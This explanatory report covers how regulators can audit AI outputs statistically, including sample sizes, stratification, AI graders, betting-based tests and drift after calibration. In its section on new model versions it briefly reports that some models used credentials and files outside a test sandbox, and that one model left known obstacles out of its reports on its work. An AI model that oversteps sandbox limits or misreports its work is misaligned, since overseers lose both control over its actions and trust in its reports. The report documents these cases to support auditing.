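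The unit here is the letter. For a chatbot, the whole conversation is usually a better unit, since the chatbot may correct a wrong answer later. For an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, the unit is the run from the first instruction to the result. The choice of unit affects what the tolerable rate means. If each of an agent's 20 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 2% of its runs contain a failure, so the agent meets a 1% limit per step but exceeds a 1% limit per run.

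Published test results don't always use one unit consistently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported harmful results on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but it counted prompts. Users receive responses, but nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from the published numbers.

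### What counts as a wrong letter

The auditor needs a written definition of failure before drawing the sample. In this example, a letter fails if it gives the wrong decision, amount or dates under the law in force and the evidence the agency held when it sent the letter. An error of any size counts. A letter that leaves out the right of appeal but states the entitlement correctly does not fail, although the auditor could count such letters separately. If the agency can't produce the case file, the letter fails.

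The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. The office audits the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where an automated system granted about 8,100 claims for death benefits in a year. The system follows fixed rules rather than using a language model, but its auditors faced the same choices. They examined 160 decisions and found that nine had led to improper payments. This put the improper payment rate for all the decisions at about 5%, or at least 2% on a cautious estimate. All 160 decisions broke the requirements for listing evidence.

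The department's manual also required a detailed explanation of each decision, and 159 of the 160 letters lacked one. The auditors reported this in March 2025, and the department removed the requirement that month. The auditors agreed that a short explanation is often enough. But an agency that can change the definition of a failure can cut its failure rate from 99% to 0% without changing any of its letters, so the regulator should judge each letter by the rules in force when the agency sent it.

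### The reference check

A qualified caseworker who doesn't work for the agency reads the original case file and works out the entitlement before opening the letter. Reading the letter first might make them more likely to agree with it. A second caseworker repeats some of the checks, and a senior colleague settles any disagreements. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, a proposed audit design for AI systems in use, deVadoss (2026) warns that an operator who controls this step can corrupt the whole audit.

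The Department of Veterans Affairs already reviewed the quality of its automated decisions, using a checklist that focused on whether the system had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right decision. The checklist left out several items the law requires in the letter, so reviewers could complete it without noticing that those items were missing. The department argued that checklists for human work are designed to catch variation between people, which an automated system doesn't have. That is true, but if an automated rule leaves out a required item, the item will be missing from every letter the rule produces. The VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the checklist in July 2026, while its recommendation to fix and monitor the automation remained open.

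If each reference check takes an hour, one caseworker would need about eight weeks to check 299 letters. AI graders might reduce this work, but people would still have to check the graders.

### Letters that can do more harm

The overall failure rate can be low even when the rate is high among the letters that matter most. Suppose 100,000 of the letters cut or stop a benefit and 5% of these are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the other 900,000. The overall rate is 0.68%, which is within a 1% limit. A random sample of 299 would contain only about 30 letters that cut or stop a benefit. Even if all 30 were correct, the auditor could only rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% for that group.

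The auditor can divide the log by how much harm an error would do and sample each group, or stratum, separately. A sample of 299 letters that cut or stop a benefit gives the same assurance about that group as a sample of 299 from all the letters gives about the log as a whole.

deVadoss calculates that a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases requires an audit 100 times the size of the group's own sample. This is the cost of waiting for members of the group to turn up in a sample of everyone. If the log records the type of letter, the auditor can sample the group directly and avoid the extra cost. They can't do this for people whom the agency's records don't identify, such as those who have trouble reading.

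To estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor has to weight each stratum by its share of all letters. Suppose they check 299 letters from each stratum and find six failures among the letters that cut or stop a benefit and none among the rest. The failure rate is about 2% in the first stratum, which contains a tenth of all letters, so the overall estimate is 0.2%. Dividing 6 by 598 would give 1%, which is too high because the first stratum makes up half of the sample.

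Equal samples from unequal groups also make the overall estimate less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when the checks were divided in proportion to group size. A regulator who wants a separate conclusion about the most harmful letters may still prefer equal samples, and can add letters from the larger group to improve the overall estimate.

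### Drawing the sample

The auditor selects the letters with random numbers, and the agency has no part in the choice. The agency may worry that the auditor will swap letters after seeing the results. deVadoss suggests that the auditor choose the sample secretly in advance and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, a code that hides the selection but prevents the auditor from changing it unnoticed. When the auditor later discloses the selection, anyone can check it against the code. For this to work, the agency and its system must not be able to identify which letters the auditor will check until the letters have gone out.

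### The calibration phase

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, has the public authority first decide what failure rate is acceptable, and treats this as a value judgement. The sample size is then calculated mathematically. At a tolerable rate of 1%, a system that passes could still send almost 10,000 wrong letters a year, so the authority has to decide whether that is acceptable.

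With a tolerable failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, a system passes if the regulator checks 299 letters and finds no failures. A system that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has about a 22% chance of passing (0.995²⁹⁹). The regulator can give such systems a better chance by checking more letters and allowing some failures. Every plan in the table below passes a system with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time.

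| Failures allowed | Letters to check | Chance of passing at a 0.2% failure rate | Chance of passing at a 0.5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | more than 99% | 77% |

Suppose the regulator chooses 1,049 letters and allows five failures. This takes about 750 more hours than the 299-letter test, but a system with a 0.2% failure rate will almost always pass.

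The auditor has to choose the row before seeing any results. If they find one failure in 299 letters and then extend the sample to 473 because that row allows one, a system at the 1% limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same point about auditing a detector of AI-written text, where an auditor who wants to stop early needs a method designed for early stopping.

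The regulator could also base the sample size on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A system with a 0.5% failure rate is only about 4.5 times as likely as one with a 1% rate to produce 299 correct letters, so 299 correct letters are fairly weak evidence for the better system. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks approving a bad system is 100 times worse than delaying a good one, and who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. That regulator would need 915 letters without a failure. The required sample size depends on the starting odds, which the regulator would have to guess.

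### The reduced phase

If the system passes, the auditor can check fewer letters in each later quarter. At 60% confidence, the level that EU rules allowed for systems rated highly reliable, the auditor must check 92 letters and find no failures to support a tolerable rate of 1% (ln 0.40 / ln 0.99 = 91.2). If calibration takes one quarter, the auditor checks 1,049 letters in that quarter and 92 in each of the next three. That is 1,325 letters a year instead of 4,196, a reduction of 68%.

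The smaller sample is much weaker on its own:

| True failure rate | Chance that 92 letters contain no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 2% | 16% |

If the system's failure rate rises to 2%, it has a 16% chance of passing the next quarterly check and a 2.4% chance of passing the next two. At a 2% failure rate, the agency sends 5,000 wrong letters a quarter, many of them before the auditor notices the problem.

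The rest of the assurance has to come from the agency's controls, which can miss at most 12.5% of material errors if audit risk is to stay at 5%. To test this, the auditor can plant 23 randomly chosen errors among the drafts that the agency's reviewers usually check. If the reviewers catch all 23, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss no more than 12.5% of such errors. If reviewers see only some of the letters, the auditor also has to count wrong letters that never reach them as misses.

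### Returning to heavy checking

The regulator should write down the conditions for returning to heavy checking before the reduced phase begins. In this design, any one of the following is enough:

- The auditor finds a wrong letter in the reduced sample.
- The agency changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the data it uses.
- A control fails its test, for example because a reviewer misses a planted error.
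- A year has passed since the last calibration phase.

deVadoss similarly withdraws approval after an alarm, a mismatch between the approved system and the one in use, or an expiry date.

When one of these happens, the auditor draws 1,049 new letters from the current quarter. If no more than five are wrong, the reduced phase resumes in the next quarter. Otherwise, heavy checking continues every quarter and the agency has to find and fix the cause. The agency should search its log for other letters with the same fault and correct them, whatever the result of the larger sample.

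This rule will produce false alarms. A system with a 0.5% failure rate has a 37% chance each quarter of at least one failure in 92 letters. If the regulator finds that too disruptive, the auditor can check 202 letters and return to heavy checking only after two failures. The confidence level remains 60%, but the chance of a false alarm falls to 27%. The chance of passing a system whose failure rate has risen to 2% also falls, from 16% to 9%.

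Repeated calibration causes another problem. A system at the 1% limit passes a given calibration test 5% of the time, but if it takes ten separate tests, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one. deVadoss compares two remedies:

- The auditor can halve the permitted risk at each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Without any allowed failures, this requires 368 letters on the first attempt and about 69 more on each later one, so good systems find it harder and harder to pass.
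- The regulator can keep a risk budget that grows when a system passes and shrinks when it fails. This roughly limits the expected share of bad systems among all those approved, but a particular bad system may still get through.

Halving the risk seems better for a single agency that calibrates once or twice a year, while the risk budget may suit a regulator with hundreds of systems to test. deVadoss tried both methods only on simulated data.

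### Failures that come in groups

AI failures often share a cause. If the system misapplies a rule about students, it may get every letter to a student wrong. So an auditor who saves time by taking ten letters from the same batch learns less than they would from ten unrelated letters.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which compares the variance of an estimate from grouped items with its variance under simple random sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the usual approximation from Leslie Kish's work of 1965:

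design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of items in each group, or cluster, and *r* is the correlation within clusters. An *r* of 0 means the letters in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and an *r* of 1 means they all succeed or fail together. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. Dividing 300 letters by 5.5 gives about 55, so 300 letters in 30 clusters carry roughly as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no failures in 55 independent letters rules out a failure rate above 5.3%, whereas finding none in 300 would rule out a rate above 1%.

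*Who Gets Named* (2026) studied whether AI answers mention particular people by asking four models each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation among the 20 answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9. The 2,400 answers therefore provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

The design effect describes how precise an average is, and Kaur cautions that putting the smaller sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rough guide. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters, works better for clean samples. With a 1% overall failure rate and the same values of *m* and *r*, the chance that all 300 letters are correct is 41% under this model, compared with 58% under the rough method. Both are far above the 5% that the auditor wanted. To reach 5% under the beta-binomial model, the auditor would need 103 clean clusters,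 or 1,030 letters.

The auditor can avoid most of this by drawing letters individually from the whole log. Even if all million letters came in clusters of ten, about two out of three random samples of 299 would contain no two letters from the same cluster, and most of the others would contain only one such pair. Each draw would still have the same chance of hitting a wrong letter, so the usual formula would still work for the letters already sent. Shared causes make the next quarter harder to predict, because one new misreading could spoil thousands of letters at once.

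### Certifying AI diagnoses before reducing review

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (November 2026), Qiu, Sun and colleagues used a calibration set to decide which AI diagnoses could go without a clinician's review. They tested a small model that can run on a hospital's own computers. In most of the experiments, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis. The same model then rated whether the medical evidence was sufficient, without being given the diagnosis.

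The hospital first runs the system on 120 to 300 cases with known diagnoses and sets a cutoff that would accept the half with the highest ratings. It accepts cases above the cutoff without review only if it can conclude with 95% confidence that the system is correct on at least 95% of them. If the system fails this test, the hospital runs it five times per case and repeats the test on the cases where the runs agree most. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

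Qiu and colleagues simulated this by randomly splitting each set of cases 200 times into a calibration part and a test part:

| Cases | Calibration cases | Approved and met the target | Approved but missed the target | All cases sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common acute conditions | 300 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 300 | 96% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Many specialties (target lowered to 90%) | 150 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
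| Liver cancer | 120 | 28% | 0% | 72% |

The procedure rarely approved a system that then missed the target. For abdominal pain, it usually needed the five runs. Across many specialties, the small model was correct in only 55% of its highest-rated cases, and the procedure never approved it.

The liver cancer result has the same cause as the low pass rate in the 299-letter test. A single error among 60 cases, half of the 120, was enough for rejection. In the full set of liver cases, about 99% of the highest-rated diagnoses were correct, yet the procedure sent everything to clinicians in 72% of the splits. All the highest-rated cases also had the more common of two cancers, so approval would not show how well the model recognises the rarer one.

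The confidence level is slightly lower than it appears. Qiu and colleagues use an approximate formula that requires 52 cases without an error, while the exact formula requires 59. A system that is wrong 5% of the time passes the 52-case test 6.9% of the time. Giving the system a second chance on the same calibration cases raises this risk further, and Qiu and colleagues calculate that requiring 73 cases without an error would compensate.

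The study used past records and drew its calibration and test cases from the same sets, so it can't show how long an approval would last in a working hospital. The small model also judged whether its own diagnoses were correct. A larger model agreed with those judgments on more than 99% of the acute cases, but on only 86 to 90% of the cases from many specialties. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how much clinician time the procedure would save, and they recommend continued monitoring without setting a sample size.

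### Auditing AI labels in company filings

The other study from November 2026 is closer to the letter audit because it sampled from a complete list of outputs. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used a language model to classify 26,279 passages about AI in the filings of large American companies. Each passage was labelled by whether it described AI that the company was already using.

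A human annotator first checked 200 passages, chosen to include many that the model had probably got wrong. Karasan then drew 800 more at random from the remaining 26,079, within 150 strata based on the model's label, the period, the type of filing and the industry. Each error in this second sample was weighted by the number of passages it represented, so an error from a stratum where one in 40 passages was sampled counted as 40 errors.

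The model had labelled 11.6% of the passages as describing AI in use. The audit's estimate was 16.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.0 to 19.0%. Of the passages the model labelled this way, 80.6% did describe AI in use, but the model found only 56.6% of all such passages. It wrongly included about 590 passages and missed nearly 1,900. An audit of only the passages the model picked out would have found the wrong inclusions but none of the missed passages. For the same reason, an auditor of benefit letters should sample both the letters that the agency's filters flagged and those they let through.

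Karasan decided in advance to use the model's labels without correction only if at least 85% of its positive labels were right. Fewer were, so the study reports corrected numbers throughout. The correction changed the estimated share of passages describing AI in use much more than it changed the trend. With or without the correction, that share fell by about half between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025.

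The reference check is the weakest part of the study. An AI-assisted review changed the annotations on 68 of the first 200 passages, although many of the changes may not have affected whether a passage counted as AI in use. Karasan has no measure of how often two independent annotators would agree, and the confidence interval does not account for annotation errors. An alternative set of annotations for 300 of the passages gives an overall share of 15.7%. Karasan also used the audited passages to improve the model's instructions, so the model's accuracy on new passages is probably somewhat lower than these figures. A regulator would have the same problem if it used the same letters to fix a system and to certify it, so it should draw a new sample once the operator has finished making changes.

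## Can AI graders and adaptive testing reduce the number of outputs people must check?

A caseworker who needs an hour per letter would spend about six months checking the 1,049 benefit letters in a calibration phase. An AI grader, a second AI system that evaluates the first one's outputs, could read all million letters in the log and flag those that appear wrong. Auditors can also use earlier results to choose which letters to check next. Both methods can reduce human work, but they save less as failures become rarer.

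The grader can't simply replace the caseworkers. Suppose 2% of letters are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the good letters. It classifies 98.6% of letters correctly, but it flags 2.58% of the log (16,000 wrong letters and 9,800 good ones). An auditor who used that figure as the failure rate would overstate it by more than a quarter, and grading more letters would not reduce this error.

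### Correcting the grader's average

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to correct the grader's average score. The grader scores every output, people check a small random sample, and the auditor adjusts the average using the difference between the human and grader scores on that sample. Survey statisticians already had a similar method, the difference estimator.

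Let *g* be 1 if the grader flags a letter and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if the caseworker finds the letter wrong and 0 if not. Then:

estimated failure rate = (average of *g* over the log) − (average of *g* − *y* over the checked letters)

Suppose a caseworker checks 700 random letters and finds 14 wrong, while the grader flagged 18 of the 700. The grader's count is too high by 4 in 700, or 0.57 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.58% gives 2.01%.

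The estimate is right on average even with a bad grader, as long as the auditor picks the letters to check at random and doesn't tune the grader on them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even informally adjusting the grader after looking at disagreements as cheating, because the grader then does better on the checked letters than on the rest.

How much work the grader saves depends on the variance of the estimate. If people check *n* letters and the grader alone scores another *N*, the variance is

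Var(*g*) / *N* + Var(*g* − *y*) / *n*

With a million letters, the first term is negligible. In the second, *g* − *y* is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 whenever the grader is right. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write its variance in terms of the grader's error rates. With a failure rate *θ*, a catch rate *s*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a flagged share *p*, it is

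(1 − *θ*)*f* + *θ*(1 − *s*) − (*p* − *θ*)²

In the example, this is 0.0098 + 0.0040 − 0.00003, or about 0.0138. Without a grader, the variance per letter is *θ*(1 − *θ*), or 0.0196. The ratio of the two variances is 0.70, so 702 human checks with the grader give the same precision as 1,000 without it, which is 30% fewer.

This plain version counts every flag as a whole failure, although only 62% of flagged letters are wrong. When the grader is poor, it can be less precise than ignoring the grader altogether. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the grader a weight, *λ*:

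estimated failure rate = (average of *y* over the checked letters) + *λ* × (average of *g* over the log − average of *g* over the checked letters)

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the plain version. For a large log, the best weight is the covariance of *g* and *y* divided by the variance of *g*, which is 0.62 here. The variance per checked letter then falls to *θ*(1 − *θ*)(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the caseworker's. In the example *ρ*² is 0.49, so 513 human checks give the same precision as 1,000 without the grader.

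### False alarms and rare failures

The number of human checks a grader saves falls quickly as the system gets better. In the table, the grader stays the same and only the system's failure rate changes. The last two columns show how many human checks are needed with the grader to match the precision of 1,000 checks without it.

| Failure rate | Flags that are false alarms | Human checks, plain version | Human checks, best weight |
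|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 321 | 307 |
| 2% | 38% | 702 | 513 |
| 1% | 55% | 1,196 | 649 |
| 0.5% | 71% | 2,185 | 774 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10,104 | 942 |

False alarms come from good letters, so their number hardly changes as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the log contains 1,000 wrong letters, and the grader flags 800 of them along with 9,990 good ones. The audit would still need 910 human checks if the grader caught every wrong letter but kept its 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 200 if it caught only 80% but raised no false alarms.

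For over a year, Pinterest has used an AI grader to estimate each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when 0.1% of views are violations, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes about half of the measured violations false. Pinterest therefore writes the grader's instructions to minimise false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations. Pinterest also treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until staff have graded the same items again and sent the most influential ones to human experts.

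Pinterest also samples content more often when another model gives it a high risk score, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. An auditor could similarly use the grader's flags to choose which letters people check. At a 2% failure rate, the best split is 48 flagged letters and 238 unflagged ones, and these 286 checks give the same precision as 1,000 random ones. But the unflagged sample would contain only one missed failure on average, and none 38% of the time. When it contains none, the auditor would estimate a failure rate of about 1.6% and see no sign that the grader misses any failures.

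### Tests on AI outputs

Chen and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Two AI graders predicted which answer people had preferred in three pairings of models. For each pairing, Chen and colleagues used a random tenth of the human votes (41 to 49) and repeated the draw 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of grader and pairing, the 90% confidence interval from uncorrected grades never contained the true result. With the weighted correction, about 90% of the intervals contained it, as they should.

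The correction removed the bias but probably saved no human work. Its intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the usual formula gives about 24 to 26 points for the human votes alone. The graders predicted the votes poorly, with a squared correlation between about 0.02 and 0.2.

The squared correlation is a good guide to how many human checks a grader can save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, when two translation systems are compared, the squared correlation between people's score differences and the grader's roughly equals the share of human checks saved. This measure closely tracked the actual savings in repeated draws from existing human ratings. Arawjo's simulations suggest using a grader if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, which makes each human check worth about 1.5 checks without the grader. Below 0.2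 there is hardly any gain. The grader in the table meets the 0.4 threshold at a 2% failure rate, but its squared correlation falls to 0.35 at 1% and 0.06 at 0.1%.

The correction can still be necessary when an AI grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated graders with various biases and ran ordinary statistical tests on their uncorrected scores. In one case, the grader's agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. Researchers often call such a score "almost perfect", but the tests still reported a nonexistent difference 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

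A small human sample can also make a grader look perfect. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, but if 2% of letters are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no wrong letters. Even with 92 letters, the sample size in the reduced phase, the example grader would have a 28% chance of agreeing with the caseworker on every letter. The estimated variance of the correction would then be zero, and the interval would be misleadingly narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the sample, one false alarm and one missed failure.

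Regulators often need to know only whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a human-checked sample to estimate the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The test converts the limit on failures into a limit on the share of outputs the grader flags (1% becomes 1.79% with the example grader), then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. By the paper's condition for when this beats human checks alone, the example grader would not help certify a system with a 2% failure rate, whatever the limit. It would help with a 10% failure rate and a 12% limit.

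Feng and colleagues tried this test on toxic comments, hate speech and AI answers with safety labels. It beat human checks alone when the grader was good, and prediction-powered inference usually did even better. Both fell well short of an ideal test that used the grader's true error rates. Feng and colleagues' test also relies on approximations that may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they would be for a regulator with a 1% limit.

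### Stopping early without breaking the test

Most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI fix the sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions use earlier results to choose which items people check. Auditors may also want to watch results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary tests and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when auditors do this.

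Each extra check gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. For example, an auditor who worked through the five calibration plans for the benefit letters in turn, adding letters until the system passed one, would pass a system at the 1% limit about 14% of the time instead of at most 5%.

An e-process avoids this problem by measuring evidence as winnings from an imaginary bet. Suppose the auditor starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% of letters are wrong. Each correct letter multiplies the money by 0.998 / 0.99, or about 1.008, and each wrong letter multiplies it by 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2. If exactly 1% of letters are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.998 + 0.002 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more are wrong, the auditor loses money on average.

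The auditor passes the system if the money reaches £20. Fair bets can turn £1 into £20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise an auditor who stopped at £20 would make a profit on average. This limit holds no matter when the auditor looks or stops. *Interactive rank testing by betting* (2020) explains that the auditor can also add data after a disappointing result without any correction.

With these bets, the auditor needs 373 correct letters in a row to reach £20, and about 200 more for each wrong letter. The 299-letter test is the same kind of bet, but the auditor bets everything on there being no wrong letters. This reaches £20 sooner, but a single wrong letter leaves the auditor with nothing.

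For a system with a 0.2% failure rate, the more cautious bet reaches £20 after an average of about 620 letters. The fixed plan with 1,049 letters passes the same system 98% of the time. But an e-process does worse when there is a firm limit on how many letters the auditor can check. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes the loss as often substantial. If the auditor can check at most 473 letters, the e-process passes this system 47% of the time, while a fixed plan that allows one failure passes it 76% of the time.

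### Searching for the worst group

A random sample may reveal little about a fault that affects only one kind of letter. Developers therefore often test an AI system on 10 to 50 cases that they choose as they go, following up earlier failures. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such a search can prove. They set up two opposed hypotheses:

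- **The model's hypothesis:** the system reaches a minimum accuracy, such as 85%, in every group that makes up at least a certain share of inputs, such as 5%.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set number of checks, the auditor's search will settle on groups where accuracy is below that minimum.

If the auditor can reject the model's hypothesis, the system handles a group too badly. The system passes this particular audit if the auditor can reject their own hypothesis.

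In each round, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it, has the answer judged and updates the bet. For example, the auditor might bet that accuracy is 60% rather than 85%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40 / 0.15, or 2.67, and a correct one by 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71. Four wrong answers in a row turn £1 into about £51, enough to reject the hypothesis that every group meets the 85% minimum at the 5% significance level. The auditor can change groups after every answer because each bet is fair or unfavourable in any group that meets the minimum.

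Zhou and colleagues also tried adjusting the bets to the failure rate found so far, and keeping some money back in case the search takes time to find a bad group. Using both methods together detected failures most often.

It takes more checks to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before the search budget runs out, because the search might still succeed. With a minimum accuracy of 85% and a search budget of 40 checks, a system can't pass before the 58th check, even if every answer is correct.

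The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated whether the system answered each correctly. Accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics but fell to between 25% and 40% in chemistry in the worst version. An automated auditor learned from the wording of the questions which ones the system was likely to get wrong. It found the weakness much more often than auditors who sampled evenly across subjects or learned where to look only once, at the start. Some tests reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, compared with 15 to 25 for an auditor who knew in advance where the failures were.

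These numbers are small only because the faults are very large. If the minimum accuracy were 99% and the system got 5% of one kind of letter wrong, an auditor who already knew which kind and bet on exactly 5% would need to check 70 to 110 letters on average.

The second experiment used human labels for a real AI system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and was below the 83% minimum in 11 of them. A random sample would probably have shown an acceptable average. The automated auditor learned to focus on the weak categories and needed fewer checks than all but one of the fixed-plan auditors, which had been told which categories to focus on.

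Both experiments used an automated auditor and cases whose results the researchers already had. Zhou and colleagues leave tests with human auditors to future work.

### What a targeted search leaves open

As with any hand-picked items, the failure rate among the letters in a targeted search says little about the average.

A pass also depends on the quality of the search. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing certifies the whole system only if the search would eventually find any bad group that exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. In the first experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry. Those results accurately describe the audits, but a regulator could easily mistake them for evidence that the systems are safe.

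Even a perfect search can miss a fault confined to a group below the minimum size. With a 5% minimum, the guarantee would not cover a fault that affected 40,000 of a million letters (4%) if the other letters were good enough to keep every larger group above the minimum accuracy. If the auditor writes test cases instead of drawing them from the log, the result applies to the auditor's mix of cases, which may differ from what real users ask.

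### Why people still need to check a random sample

A regulator who wants to know how often the system fails needs a random sample, and prediction-powered inference can make the estimate from that sample more precise. An e-process lets the auditor stop checking outputs once there is enough evidence to decide whether the failure rate is below the limit. A regulator who wants to know whether the system fails too often for some group of people also needs a targeted search.

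The random human checks are also the only way to learn how often the grader is wrong about the current outputs. If the grader and the operator's own filter miss the same kind of error, the grader's scores will make the outputs look better than they are. The correction can still reveal the problem if the sample contains enough of these errors and the caseworker recognises them. A targeted search based on the grader's verdicts might miss them entirely.

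The grader also saves the smallest share of human checks in the reduced phase, when the system is supposed to fail rarely. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the example grader would save only about 11% of the checks even with the best weighting, so a regulator should expect people to still check nearly all of the 92 letters each quarter.

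## When does evidence from the calibration phase stop describing the system in use?

Checking only 92 letters a quarter makes sense as long as the 1,049 letters from the calibration phase are still representative of what the system writes. They can stop being representative even if nobody changes the system, for example if different people start to apply for benefits. Some failures are also too rare to have appeared in a sample of 1,049.

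### A different mix of inputs

The overall failure rate is an average over the kinds of input a system receives, so it can rise when the mix of inputs changes, even if the system handles each kind as well as before. In the benefits example, letters that cut or stop a benefit go wrong most often. They make up a tenth of all letters, and the overall rate is 0.68%. If a new law doubles their share, the overall rate rises to 1.16%, above the 1% limit.

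An auditor who sampled the two groups separately can calculate the new overall failure rate without reading any new letters, by weighting each group's old failure rate by its new share. The calculation doesn't work for kinds of letter that were missing from the calibration sample. It also fails if the cases within a group get harder, for instance because more applicants are self-employed.

A similar shift can happen inside the provider's own computers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025. It sent about 0.8% of requests for the company's Claude model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests. A sample from mid-August would have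 understated the share of requests affected in that hour about twentyfold, although the model was the same. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change.

The mix can also be wrong from the start if the auditor's sample isn't random. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic's search of 281 open-source software projects with a Claude model produced 23,019 reports of possible security flaws. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of these reports and confirmed 90.8%. Echo, the security company that compiled the figures, thinks the 1,900 were probably not chosen at random. If so, the share of real flaws among all 23,019 could be anywhere from 7.5%, if all the unreviewed reports are false, to 99%, if they are all real.

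### New models, prompts and settings

Failure rates can differ greatly between versions of the same model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on Anthropic's tests of several models in a sandbox, a closed test environment that the company had deliberately weakened. Across more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

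| Model | Scenarios with out-of-bounds use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

An auditor who calibrated on Mythos 5 and applied the result to Mythos 5.2 would overstate the rate by a factor of almost 13. That mistake would only waste effort, but new versions can also get worse. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found it less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An operator who looked only at the typical score would not have expected either change.

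Operators can change a system's behaviour without changing the model. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes to the software around the models. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and fixed it after 15 days. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less, and withdrew it after four days.

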